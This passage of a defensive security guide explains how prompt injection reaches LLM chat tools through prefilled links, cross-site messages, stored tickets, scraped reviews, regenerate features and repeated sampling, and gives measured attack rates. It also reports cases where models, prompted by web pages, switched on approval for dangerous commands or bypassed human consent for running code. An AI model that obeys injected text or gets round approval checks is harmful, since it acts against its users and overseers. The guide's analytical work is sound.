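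Server storage also has practical drawbacks. The company has to store and protect employees' conversations. If a response fails halfway, the browser may show a turn that the server never saved, and Pydantic warns that in its framework the model does not see such a turn again. Editing or regenerating an earlier answer also requires the server to accept some changes to the history, so accepting only new messages would break those features. The maker of the second most common plugin raised this problem.

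These measures make the history authentic, but authentic turns can still be harmful. A user can steer the model over many ordinary messages, and in the measurements of longer conversations, some models lost track of the system prompt after only a few exchanges. Microsoft tells developers to treat genuine assistant messages as untrusted too, because a model wrote them. In the drafting tool, the stored history also includes the customer's complaint. If the complaint contains an injected instruction, the server sends it to the model again with every later question.

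## Text that arrives through links, stored records and web pages

A server that stores the conversation and accepts only the newest message controls which role that message gets, but it can't verify who wrote it. The browser submits whatever text is in the message box, and other people's links and websites can fill that box. A message with the user role may therefore contain text the user didn't write. Text that the server adds, such as a saved record or a product page, may also have another author.

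### Links that submit a message

The open-source project llama.cpp, which lets people run open-weight models on their own computers, includes llama-server, a server with a chat page. Corona (2026), in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*, reported in July that this page takes a message from the web address and submits it as the first message of a new conversation. An attacker can therefore put a message in a link, and the page will submit it as the user's own when the victim clicks. CSRF stands for cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which outside content makes someone's browser act on a site they use.

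The damage depends on the tools the server offers the model. If they include a command line, the message could lead the model to run commands on the victim's machine or send out files. By default the page asks the user to approve each tool call, but a user who has switched to permanent approval gets no warning. Corona suggests turning off the chat page or the tools, keeping approval for each call, or running the server in a sandbox. Requiring an API key doesn't help if the victim has saved the key in the page, because the page uses it for the planted message too.

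Hosted products have had the same fault. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes an example in ChatGPT, which the security company reported to OpenAI in April 2025. The link could also choose the model and turn on web search, settings that an assessor might have assumed the user chose. OpenAI added a protection against automatic submission that relies on `Sec-Fetch-Site`, a browser header that shows whether a request came from the same site, another site or directly from the user. Scripts on a page cannot forge this header, but a link opened from a desktop mail program may look like an address the user typed. It is therefore safer for the page to fill the box and wait for the user to press Send.

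Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Personal that began stealing data after one click on a genuine Microsoft link, so the usual anti-phishing advice to check the address before clicking would not have helped. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its January updates, and Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) found no evidence that criminals had used it.

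### Prompts posted by another website

Browsers let a page in one window send messages to a page in another, and the receiving page is supposed to check which site sent them. Open WebUI's chat page did not check this for two kinds of message, one that put text in the chat box and one that submitted it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54007* (2026), another website could therefore start a conversation in a victim's logged-in session and run the model and its tools without the victim's consent.

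According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50479* (2026), the victim had to be logged in to Open WebUI and click once, anywhere on the attacker's page. Open WebUI had a confirmation window for prompts from other sites, but it appeared only for a third kind of message, which filled the prompt box and submitted the prompt in one step. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.9.6.

The fault was in the page's script. The server received ordinary requests from a logged-in user, so neither its logs nor a review of its code would have shown anything odd. To find such faults in the drafting tool, an assessor should search the browser code for places that read values from the web address or listen for messages from other windows. Searching vulnerability lists for CWE-1427 would also miss this case, because OSV files it under CWE-346, a failure to check where a message came from.

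### What the victim's session lends the attacker

A planted message runs under the victim's account, so the model can read any data and use any tools that the victim can, and the logs list the victim as the message's author. The victim's browser can also reach servers that the attacker can't, such as a llama-server on a laptop or a tool inside the company network.

The attacker also gains the user's place in the instruction hierarchy. In the drafting tool, an instruction inside a ticket ranks below the employee's request, but the same instruction in a link would arrive as that request. It would not conflict with anything from the user, so only the system prompt could override it. The permission check behind `get_ticket` would not stop it if the employee was allowed to open the ticket.

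If the company's notification emails contain links that open a ticket and immediately generate a draft, with `ticket_id` and `tone` in the address, anyone who can email an employee can send a similar link with their own `tone` value. Checking the value on the server against the list of six tones prevents this. The chat panel accepts free text, which can't be checked against a list, so the page should wait for the employee to press Send before submitting text from a link.

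The severity rating for CVE-2026-54007 gives a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. The confidentiality rating makes sense for the attacking site, because browsers stop it from reading the answer in the other window. But Positive Technologies lists web search and terminal access among the tools an attacker could trigger, and a tool that contacts outside addresses can send data out without the attacker seeing the window.

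Approval steps limit this kind of harm only if the model can't give the approval itself. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a list of vulnerabilities filed under CWE-1427, includes two cases where approval steps failed. In MoviePilot, a media management program, the tool that ran system commands had a `confirm_dangerous` setting that the model could switch on itself when a web page contained instructions to do so. In Amazon's Strands Agents Tools before version 0.8.5, a crafted prompt could turn off the requirement for human consent to run Python code by passing a setting through a second tool.

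### Records saved by someone else

Text already stored in a database can reach the model without anyone clicking a prepared link. GitLab, a platform where companies store code and track tasks, fixed a flaw of this type, CVE-2026-96893, in October 2026. According to GCVE, a logged-in user could, under certain conditions, put crafted content into an AI agent's instructions, and the agent might then run commands attributed to other users.

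Under the rating, another user has to act first, which suggests that the content has no effect until a colleague starts the agent. GCVE's record attributes the flaw to "special elements" that GitLab failed to neutralise when it assembled the conversation, perhaps text that imitated the boundaries between parts of the prompt. A GitLab employee found the flaw. Smith (2026), in *GitLab Fixes CVSS 10 Flaw in CI/CD Regex Engine*, notes that the company publishes full details 90 days after a fix, so outsiders will have to wait until January 2027 to learn which field carried the content.

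In July, GitLab fixed CVE-2026-15077, a flaw in its AI code review. Because the review processed untrusted content, a logged-in user could get information from projects they weren't allowed to see. The review apparently had more access than the user whose text it was processing.

The nnU-Net project, which develops image-analysis software, had an AI agent sort new GitHub issues. The workflow copied each issue's title and body directly into the prompt of a Claude agent that could run commands, post comments and change labels. A setting listed the outsiders allowed to trigger the agent, but the workflow filled it with the name of whoever had just opened the issue, so anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it. The support company's nightly job, which sorts tickets by topic, also gives the model text that a stranger wrote and no employee has read.

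Short fields can carry instructions too. In Eclipse Theia, a program for writing code, the AI agent's prompt included file and folder names without distinguishing them from system instructions. Theia also loaded prompt templates automatically from the project folder, so a downloaded project could replace the agent's system prompt. Version 1.71.0 fixed both problems. In the drafting tool, the equivalent fields are the customer's display name and attachment names, which a developer may insert into the prompt on the assumption that they are harmless labels.

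Stored settings can also carry an attacker's instructions. Context7 supplies programming documentation to coding agents and lets people attach custom instructions to that documentation. GCVE lists a flaw in versions up to 2.1.2 through which an attacker's instructions could reach other people's agents whenever those agents requested documentation. The agents could then send out passwords from the victims' files or delete data.

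Companies usually clean stored text before showing it on a web page, which disables markup but leaves plain-English instructions intact. A check that runs when customers save a record also misses records from before the check existed, so the server should run any check when it builds the prompt.

### Customer reviews in the chatbot's knowledge base

The developer chooses which stored records enter the prompt, whereas retrieval-augmented generation selects text through a search. The software splits documents into pieces, finds the pieces that best match the user's question and adds them to the prompt. For a shop's chatbot, the documents are mostly the shop's own web pages, which often contain text written by customers.

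Of the 17 chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, 15 could collect a website's text automatically, and all 15 picked up third-party text from test pages. The plugins mostly strip out the page structure and keep the visible words, so a review and the shop's own product description become the same kind of plain text. Some plugins regularly collect the text again, adding new reviews without anyone's approval. A planted review stays in the knowledge base and can affect every visitor who asks about that product. Thirteen of the 15 plugins didn't show the retrieved text in the owner's dashboard, so an owner who saw a strange answer could not look up its source.

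Seven plugins inserted the retrieved text as system messages, four as assistant messages and three as user messages. Only one used the tool role, through OpenAI's search tool. The seven that used system messages were on nearly 13,000 websites in April 2025, although not every owner will have turned on page collection.

To find out whether customers' text was already reaching live chatbots, the researchers randomly picked 100 online shops with a working chatbot from the most common plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of them, and 36 showed these on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots on those 36 sites why a particular customer had complained about a product, and 13 answered with details from the reviews. The true figure is probably higher, since each chatbot was asked at most five questions and several refused to discuss customers. The researchers added nothing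 to the sites. The plugin's maker had fixed the forged-history flaw but took no steps against this one after the researchers reported it.

### Which role the retrieved text should have

Kaya and colleagues then tested how much the insertion role matters, using the simulated water-bottle shop and the same 11 models. This time the visitor was honest and asked about a product. The attack was an instruction, placed in a review on that product's page, for the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand. An attempt counted as successful only if the model ran that search and included links from the results in its answer.

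The researchers inserted the retrieved text in five ways. They also compared plain text with text inside tags that marked it as data. The table shows the average number of successes in ten runs for the basic prompt, the strict prompt and the strict prompt that bans coding, in that order.

| Where the retrieved text went | Plain text | Text inside tags |
|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 4.1 / 3.5 / 3.2 | 3.9 / 3.0 / 2.8 |
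| Separate system message (OpenAI models only) | 3.8 / 2.4 / 2.4 | 0.8 / 0.2 / 0.4 |
| User message | 3.1 / 3.8 / 3.5 | 2.4 / 3.1 / 3.2 |
| Assistant message | 1.5 / 1.0 / 1.5 | 1.8 / 2.1 / 1.8 |
| Tool message | 1.3 / 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.9 / 0.7 |

The tool role did best among the methods that worked with all the models. The separate system message with tagged text has a better result only because that row leaves out the Gemini models, which were the easiest to attack. For the OpenAI models alone, tagged text in the tool role gave 0.4, 0 and 0.

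Putting outside text in the user message worked about as badly as putting it in the system prompt. The model probably mistakes the review's instruction for the visitor's own request, as it does with planted links, and a visitor may reasonably ask a shop's chatbot to search the web. A developer who has learned to keep outside text out of the system prompt might well move it to the user message, but on these figures that would help little.

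Some of the more capable models did worst when the text was at the end of the system prompt. Under the basic prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the instruction in the review in 9 of 10 runs, but in only one when the same plain text arrived as a tool message. The older and smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 never followed it. Kaya and colleagues think larger models are better at following any instruction in the system prompt, including an attacker's. A shop that upgrades its model without changing the plugin could therefore become easier to attack.

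Tags helped the OpenAI models most. They made Gemini 2.5 Flash more vulnerable in the assistant role, where the attack never worked with plain text but succeeded in 8 or 9 runs out of 10 with tags. A team that adds tags should test them with its own model and insertion role.

The HiddenLayer benchmark tested newer models but delivered its injected text through tools, so its scores don't show that a plugin is safe if it pastes reviews into the system prompt.

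The researchers also built UGCBuster, a tool that recovers the authorship information the collectors discard. It groups a page's text by its position in the HTML and uses a language model to identify groups that look like customers' contributions, from signs such as usernames and dates. The owner can then exclude those parts from the knowledge base or review them by hand. On three pages from each of ten shops, it found the customers' contributions with one false alarm, at about five cents a page. The paper's peer reviewers noted that nobody had tested the defences against attackers who adapt to them. The labelling model is an obvious target, since it also has to process the attacker's review.

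### Recording the original author and the role

The inventory of the drafting tool had one column for who writes each field. That column needs to become two, because the party that supplies a value to the prompt is often not its author. If the company lets the tool search its help centre and gives each team a page of standing instructions, the table looks like this:

| Value | Who supplies it | Who may have written it | Role |
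|---|---|---|---|
| `tone`, `language` | Employee's browser | Employee, or the author of a link or web page that can fill them | User |
| Complaint, subject line, display name, attachment names | Server, from the ticket database | Customer | Tool |
| Help-centre article | Server, from a search | Staff, and readers who comment below the article | Tool, if the code returns it as a tool result |
| Team's standing instructions | Server, from a settings page | Every account that can edit the page | System |

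The third column names who can write to each value, so "the database" is not a valid entry. If several people can write to a value, the assessor should treat it as coming from the least trusted of them. On a test copy, the assessor can confirm the entries by putting a harmless invented word into each source, such as a made-up product name in a comment, and looking for it in the finished request. The message that contains the word shows the role, and if the word appears in an unexpected message, the table is missing a row.

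## Inputs that a regenerate feature adds

Suppose the support company's server now checks `tone` and `language` against fixed lists. The first draft then depends on the fixed instructions, the stored ticket and two menu choices, so employees can no longer add their own text to the prompt. An assessor who tests only the Generate button would record that customers can attempt injection but employees can't.

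However, a Regenerate button with a comment box appears below the finished draft. An employee might write that the parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday, and the server sends this comment to the model with the old draft. The box is the tool's first free-text field for employees. Because it appears only after the first answer, an assessor who saves only the first request won't see it.

LibreChat's *Message Actions* shows that the available controls depend on the state of a conversation. A Regenerate button appears under the model's replies but not under the user's messages. A Continue button appears only when the latest reply stopped early, for example because it reached the length limit. To record a Continue request, an assessor first has to get a reply that stops early.

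### What each kind of retry adds

Products use "regenerate" and "retry" for several operations that send different inputs to the model. Their documentation rarely gives the message role of the added text, so this table lists the roles an ordinary implementation would use.

| Variant | What the request adds | Text the model reads, and its role | What changes only the handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | ID of the conversation, and often of the old answer | The earlier history, in its original roles | The IDs, which select the stored text |
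| Preset, such as "shorter" | The preset's name or its full wording | An extra instruction, as user | Some presets change only a setting |
| Written feedback | The comment and the old answer's ID | The comment, as user, and often the old answer, as assistant | The ID |
| Edited message | New text and the message's ID | The new text, in the role of the message it replaces | The ID |
| Continued answer | The partial answer or its ID | The partial answer, as assistant | A flag that asks for a continuation |
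| Other model | The model's name | Nothing new | The model, and sometimes its temperature or effort level |

Cloudscape's *Response regeneration* (2025), design guidance from Amazon Web Services, defines a plain retry as sending the model the same input again. The answer differs because word selection is partly random. Any messages after the old answer disappear from the conversation. A user who types "try again" sends a new message instead, so the old answer stays in the history.

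A retry reuses the original input only if the server saved it. If the drafting tool calls `get_ticket` again for each retry, the model also reads whatever the customer has added to the ticket since the first draft.

Even a plain retry, in which the user adds no text, needs identifiers. In Ably's *Edit and regenerate*, a guide to building chat pages, the request contains the IDs of the old answer and the user message before it. In LangChain's *Branching chat*, which covers a framework for building agents, the browser sends the ID of a saved conversation state and leaves the input undefined. An empty object counts as new input there, so a tester should check whether a server that expects a plain retry also accepts text.

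The AI SDK's `regenerate` function takes an optional message ID and, without one, redoes the last answer. According to AI SDK's *useChat()*, it also accepts extra headers and body fields. AI SDK's *Chatbot* shows such fields on an ordinary message, including a temperature and a length limit, and a developer could attach the same ones to a retry. Applications that use this function can therefore send quite different requests, so a reviewer has to look at each call.

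A preset adds an instruction that the user selects instead of typing. AI Design Patterns' *ChatGPT* lists five options in ChatGPT's menu: try again, add details, be more concise, search the web and think longer. Dartmouth College's chat service offers the first three, and Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* explains that the choice goes back to the model as feedback. SAP's guidelines for business software describe a Regenerate button with a similar dropdown.

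If the browser sends only a preset's name and the server supplies the prompt text, the user can't write any of it. If the browser sends the text itself, the user can replace it with anything, as with `tone`. An option to search the web brings third-party pages into an answer that may not have used any before. An option to think longer probably changes only a setting, although some models receive their effort level as a line in the system message.

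Blockbrain's *Regenerate a Response* describes a menu whose first entry, "Custom Prompt", lets the user type an instruction for improving the answer. According to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, Gemini users can regenerate only the latest response, and they ask for a simpler or shorter version in their next message. A comment box adds little to a chat application, where users can already type anything, but it matters much more in a tool with no other text field.

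Comment boxes attached to ratings look similar, such as the one LibreChat gives users to explain why a reply needs improvement. These comments may only be stored in a database, but they belong in the inventory if the company later has a model summarise them.

Editing a message replaces an earlier turn. Gemini answers again when a user changes a prompt, according to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, and in the AI SDK a message sent with an existing ID replaces the old one. When a LibreChat user reruns an edited message, the application keeps the files and quoted excerpts attached to the original, so the new request can include a whole document even if the user typed only a few words.

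Some applications also let users edit the model's replies. LibreChat lets users edit a reply's text and reasoning but shows tool calls as read-only. Version 0.9.4 of Open WebUI made tool calls editable too and lets the model continue from the edited state, according to the release notes in alexlebens.dev's *chore(deps): update ghcr.io/open-webui/open-webui docker tag to v0.9.4*. Kaya and colleagues forged assistant messages in website chatbots, and these editors offer the same ability as a feature. That may be acceptable in a personal assistant, where users can mislead only their own model. A company that adds such an editor to a tool with rules to enforce has to treat every assistant turn as user-controlled.

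An application can continue a partial answer by putting it at the end of the history in the assistant role and letting the model carry on. If the browser supplies the partial text, the user can write the opening of the answer. Loading the text from storage prevents this, but if the request contains a length limit, the user can still choose where the answer breaks off.

Regenerating an answer with a different model adds no text to the input. GitHub (2025) announced that Copilot Chat users could retry an answer with another model, which receives the same prompt and the earlier conversation. Switching can still greatly change how likely an injection is to succeed, since the models in the HiddenLayer benchmark differed widely in how often they resisted injected tool text.

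A user may be able to change the model without sending a model name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may continue with another model once a user reaches a usage limit. In an application with a similar fallback, a user could press Regenerate repeatedly to reach the limit quickly and force the switch.

### Where the feedback and the old draft end up

The drafting tool's server has to combine the comment with the material behind the first draft. Its code might look like this:

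```python
r = request.json
messages = first_request(r["ticket_id"], r["tone"], r["language"])
old = load_draft(r["message_id"])

messages.append({"role": "assistant", "content": old.text})
messages.append({"role": "user", "content": f"Revise the draft: {r['feedback']}"})

reply = call_model(model=r["model"], messages=messages)
```

The comment is in the user role, which is appropriate because an employee wrote it. A developer could easily have put it in the system prompt instead, because a comment about style resembles the style rules already there. That would give the employee's words the same authority as the developer's.

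In the user role, the comment still has lower priority than the instruction "Never promise a refund". But a ban on unrelated tasks would not cover a request to mention a refund, because that is also a request to revise the draft. Such a ban would not cover the water-bottle chatbots' notices either.

The old draft is harder to classify because the model wrote it after reading the customer's ticket. If the customer got the model to copy a sentence from the ticket into the first draft, that sentence returns as the model's own earlier words. It has moved from the tool role to the assistant role without anyone forging a message. If the developer instead quotes the draft inside the user message, above the comment, the sentence moves into the employee's role.

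No one appears to have published measurements of attacks through a regenerate control. The product pages give no attack rates, and Kaya and colleagues tested chatbots without the feature, so any estimate of the risk has to be inferred from the design. The nearest evidence is their experiment with planted reviews, where attacks succeeded more often when the review text was in the user message than when it was in an assistant message. If drafts behave like reviews, the code above uses the safer position. Drafts may behave differently, because a review contains a stranger's text unchanged while a draft contains only what the model kept of it.

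The tool may also have the browser send the draft instead of using the stored copy. Employees often correct a draft by hand before asking for another version, and the developer may want the model to see those corrections. With this design, the employee can write the whole assistant message.

### A message ID selects what the model reads

The AI SDK guide includes server code for an application that stores its own conversations. A regenerate request contains a chat ID, a message ID and a trigger that names the operation. The server loads the chat, finds the message, removes it and everything after it, and sends the remaining turns to the model.

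The message ID never appears in the prompt, but it determines which stored turns do. A user can therefore remove turns from the end of a conversation by regenerating an earlier answer, even though the server holds the history. This is usually the purpose of the feature, but it becomes a problem if one of the removed turns was a restriction. For example, an application might withdraw a tool partway through a conversation by adding a system message, which it stores with the other turns. A user who regenerates an answer from before that message gets the tool back unless the server reapplies the restriction.

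The example also accepts values it doesn't recognise. If no message has the given ID, the server doesn't cut the history, so the model receives a conversation that ends with the answer the user rejected. If the trigger is unknown, the server calls the model with the stored conversation unchanged. The browser code raises an error for an unknown trigger, but a request sent directly to the server bypasses that check.

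A developer could run into this by accident. The guide's example uses the trigger names `submit-user-message` and `regenerate-assistant-message`, while the toolkit's reference page lists `submit-message` and `regenerate-message`. A server that checks for the first pair but receives the second would never cut the history or add a new message. A tester can look for such mistakes by sending a retry with an invented message ID and comparing its input token count with a normal retry's.

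### Checks missing from the second route

Developers often add Regenerate after Generate works, and they may give it its own endpoint or its own branch in the server code. Every check on Generate must then cover Regenerate too. The drafting tool's Regenerate request repeats `ticket_id`, `tone` and `language`. If the company checked `tone` against its list of six tones only in the code behind Generate, an edited `tone` would still reach the model through Regenerate. Input length limits and filters that screen text for attacks can be missed in the same way.

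There is little evidence that regenerate routes in particular have this fault. A copy of Open WebUI's release notes, changelogs-info's *Open WebUI Changelog*, mentions stricter default permission checks for regenerating and deleting messages. It is unclear from the wording whether users could previously regenerate answers without permission.

Better documented cases involve routes other than regeneration. Corgea's *Open WebUI's chat completion API allows tool restrictions to be bypassed* covers CVE-2026-45350, a flaw in the ordinary chat interface. A user could name a tool server in the request, and Open WebUI would connect to it with stored credentials even if the user had not been given access. Since version 0.8.6, Open WebUI checks for access and skips the server if the user has none. CVE-2026-44556 was a similar flaw, in which one of two chat addresses did not check who could use a model.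 Both cases show that a restriction can apply on one route and not on another.

Some products control regeneration with a permission. Open WebUI's *Permissions* lists separate permissions for regenerating a response, continuing it, editing messages, changing a conversation's system prompt and changing settings such as temperature. A user has a permission if the default settings or any of their groups grant it, so an administrator who wants to withdraw regeneration has to switch it off in the defaults and in every group the user belongs to. A tester should send a regeneration request from an account without the permission, because a missing button doesn't show that the server would reject the request.

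Hiding a menu is even weaker evidence that users can't supply these inputs. *open-webui 0.6.22* (2025) added an interface preference that turns the menu of guided regeneration options on or off. In LibreChat, a user can also get much the same result as Regenerate by opening an old message in the editor and pressing Rerun without changing it.

Differences between versions of a product can reveal what its server accepts. In *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, users complained that ChatGPT no longer let them edit or retry earlier turns after they sent a new message. One user replied that the mobile app still allowed it for anyone who had not updated. If so, the server presumably still accepted requests that the newer interface didn't offer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* later described editing any message and retrying any response. An assessor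 who had removed the edit and retry fields from the inventory when the buttons disappeared would have had to add them again.

### Identifiers that lead to other people's text

A retry request has to identify the answer it replaces, so the server looks up a stored record using an ID that the user can change. The closest documented case is the Edit button in Meta AI, an assistant that also generates images. *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts* (Sandeep, 2025) describes the request this button sent, which contained an instruction, such as a new colour for a car, and the IDs of a stored set of images, a message and a conversation.

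The server did not check whether the image set belonged to the logged-in user. When Sandeep, who founded the security company Appsecure, entered the ID of someone else's set, the server returned that person's original prompt and the generated content. An attacker could find these IDs in shared links or guess them from their predictable format. Sandeep reported the flaw on 26 December 2024. Meta deployed a temporary fix within a month, and Sandeep confirmed the full fix on 24 April 2025. Meta paid a $10,000 bounty and said it had found no evidence of abuse.

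Meta's code called this operation "reimagine". It edits an existing image instead of repeating the original prompt, but its request, like a retry with written feedback, combines the ID of an old output with a new instruction. The server returned the stored prompt itself, so no prompt injection was necessary.

Open WebUI's CVE-2026-45349 is less closely related to regeneration. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2726* (2026), any user could continue another user's conversation by sending their own API key and the other person's chat ID to the main chat endpoint, because the server did not check who owned the chat. Both users needed access to the same model, and the attacker had to know the chat ID, which appears in the chat's URL.

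The same entry warns that attackers could read private conversations this way, presumably by asking the model what someone had said earlier. Since version 0.9.0, released in April 2026, the server has checked who owns an existing chat and responded to other users, except administrators, as if the chat did not exist. OSV's *CVE-2026-45349* (2026) classifies the flaw as CWE-639, which covers programs that fetch a record by a user-supplied ID without checking that the user may access it.

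The attacker in this case added a new turn, but a regenerate request also refers to a stored conversation, so its server code needs the same comparison between the chat's owner and the user. The user's identity has to come from the login session. Some examples in the AI SDK guide put a `user_id` in the request body, next to values such as the temperature. If a server compared the chat's owner with that field, anyone could pass the check by sending the owner's ID.

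In the drafting tool's code, `load_draft` accepts any ID. An employee could supply the ID of a colleague's draft and ask the model to repeat it unchanged. The permission check behind `get_ticket` would not stop this, because the draft already contains details from a ticket the colleague was allowed to open.

The server also has to check that the draft belongs to the ticket, in addition to checking who owns each. An employee may have legitimate access to two tickets, and a request could combine the `ticket_id` of one with the `message_id` of a draft for the other. Both ownership checks would pass, and the reply to one customer could include the other's order details. A fault in the page could cause this without any attacker.

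### The Regenerate rows in the inventory

The inventory for the Generate button had no row for employees' own text apart from edited menu values. Regenerate adds these:

| Field | Who may have written it | Allowed values | Role it reaches | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `message_id` | Employee, by editing the request | Interface: the draft on screen. Server: any stored draft | None | Selects the old draft that the model reads |
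| Old draft | The model, using the customer's words, or the employee if the browser sends the text | Any text | Assistant | Gives the model a text to revise, and possibly instructions |
| `feedback` | Employee | Interface and server: any text | User | Directs the revision, or adds any other request |
| `model` | Employee, through a menu | Interface: listed models. Server: any name the provider accepts | None | Decides which model answers, and so its cost and how well it resists injection |

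The `ticket_id`, `tone` and `language` rows need a second copy for this button, because the checks recorded for Generate may not apply here.

The old draft has its own row although the request contains only its ID. An assessor who listed only the three new values in the browser's request would miss the draft, which is the one added input that can carry a customer's words into the assistant role.

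The `feedback` row also needs a note on how long the text lasts. The assessor can check this with the invented-word test by pressing Regenerate twice, with a different word in each comment. If the finished prompt for the second retry still contains the first word in a user message, the server keeps old comments, and anything an employee writes will reach the model again on every later retry of that draft.

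## Repeated attempts at the same request

If the company removes the comment box and the model menu, so that Regenerate sends only identifiers and the server rebuilds the original request from storage, nobody can use the button to add text to the prompt. The button can still help an attacker, though. Because word selection is partly random, the model might ignore an instruction planted in a ticket most of the time but follow it in a few drafts, and each press produces another draft.

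A dishonest employee who wants a refund promise in writing can keep requesting new drafts until one contains it. An honest employee can also unknowingly help a dishonest customer who has put an instruction in the ticket. If the model refuses to answer or comments on the strange instruction, the employee sees a bad draft and requests another, which gives the attack a second chance. Server code that automatically retries after an unusable answer has the same effect.

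### The chance of at least one success

Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that one result doesn't change the chances of the next, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In every other case at least one succeeds:

*P*(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 2%, the chance that all *k* = 50 attempts fail is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. An assessor who tries this attack once will almost certainly see it fail, but someone who repeats it 50 times is more likely than not to succeed.

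It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent when each plain retry starts from the same input. The assumption is weaker when a user types "try again" into a chat, because the model may stay consistent with the refusal in its history. A Regenerate button therefore probably gives an attacker a better chance of success than a new message does.

### Why the average can mislead

The formula applies to the success probability of a single request, but tests usually report an average over many. Suppose one request in ten succeeds 20% of the time and the other nine never succeed. The average is still 2%. After 50 attempts at each request, nearly all of those that can succeed have done so at least once, since the chance of failing every time is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. The attacker has therefore succeeded on about 10% of requests, far below the 64% that the formula gives for the 2%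 average.

The error always goes in this direction because the curve 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ flattens as *p* rises. Putting the average *p* into the formula therefore gives a result at least as high as the true share of requests that break. The two are equal only if every request has the same *p* or *k* is 1.

However, the 2% average also hides the much higher success rate of the weak requests. Ten attempts at one of them have an 89% chance of producing at least one success, and an attacker who finds the wording of a weak request can reuse it. An assessor therefore needs to know how the successes are spread across requests.

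### A hundred answers to the same request

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues measured the effect of repetition alone. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection has a different goal, but repeated sampling helps in the same way.

The researchers took 50 harmful requests from a standard test set and sent each one 100 times to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open-weight model. They did not reword or disguise the requests. They kept the temperature at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. In the main part of the study, the model had answered each of these requests once, and no answer had counted as a success. With 100 answers, the result depended on the judge:

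| Judge | What counts as a success | One answer per request | 100 answers per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | A model trained on human preferences scores the answer as risky | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with written criteria | The answer doesn't refuse, and is specific and convincing enough | 0% | 50% |
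| Reading by hand | One researcher's judgement | – | about 42% |

The percentages are shares of requests with at least one successful answer, so the 100% does not mean every answer was harmful. Some answers counted as successful were incoherent text containing words from the request. Repetition magnifies such mistakes, because a judge that wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers would pass at least one of 100 harmless answers about 63% of the time.

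The reading by hand was informal, but it largely agreed with the Qwen3 judge, so the rise from zero is probably not just due to lenient judging. The rise also shows that a single pass can establish little. If every answer to each of the 50 requests had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be about 0.5% for 42% of requests to succeed at least once in 100 answers. At that rate, one answer to each request would produce no successes about three times in four.

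In a smaller test in the same study, the formula overestimated the success rate. On another open model, Vicuna-7B, an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer each and on 66% with five. The formula predicts 85% for five answers, assuming the attack is equally likely to succeed on every request.

Nguyen and colleagues build on 2023 work in which Huang and colleagues showed that text generation settings can expose weaknesses in open models. The new experiment used only default settings. It covered one small, old model and was run only once, so its percentages don't carry over to current commercial models. The researchers hypothesize that safety training may make harmful answers rarer without ruling them out.

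### Injection rates by number of attempts

The best published figures for stronger models come from the security company Gray Swan's tests, which developers quote in the system cards for new models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an attacker succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

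Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and newer models do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports attack success rates of 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at fifteen. The benchmark contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from a series of public competitions because they worked on several models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an early competition in the series. Among models from other developers, attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 9.2% of the time against the most resistant model and between 24% and 53% of the time against most. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives 3.1% at one attempt and 20.0% at fifteen for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol on an earlier version of the benchmark.

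The next table compares these measurements with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate. The prediction for Fable 5.1 uses the unrounded rate of five successes in 7,124 runs.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
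| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The measured rates are mostly below the formula's values, and the gap widens with more attempts, as expected if some scenarios are much weaker than others. The rows come from three versions of the tests, so they do not rank the models. Opus 5's rate at fifteen attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks.

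These figures also don't transfer directly to a Regenerate button, which resends the same attack. They give the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within a given number of attempts, which implies that the attacker can switch to a different one after a failure.

Gray Swan also runs a harder test, in which an automated attacker that has learned from the test scenarios gets 200 attempts at each. In the July card, 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. All of these successes, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, came from one of the 14 scenarios. If the scenarios had been equally weak, the formula would have predicted about nine broken ones. The result is close to the worked case above, where one request is weak and many others hold.

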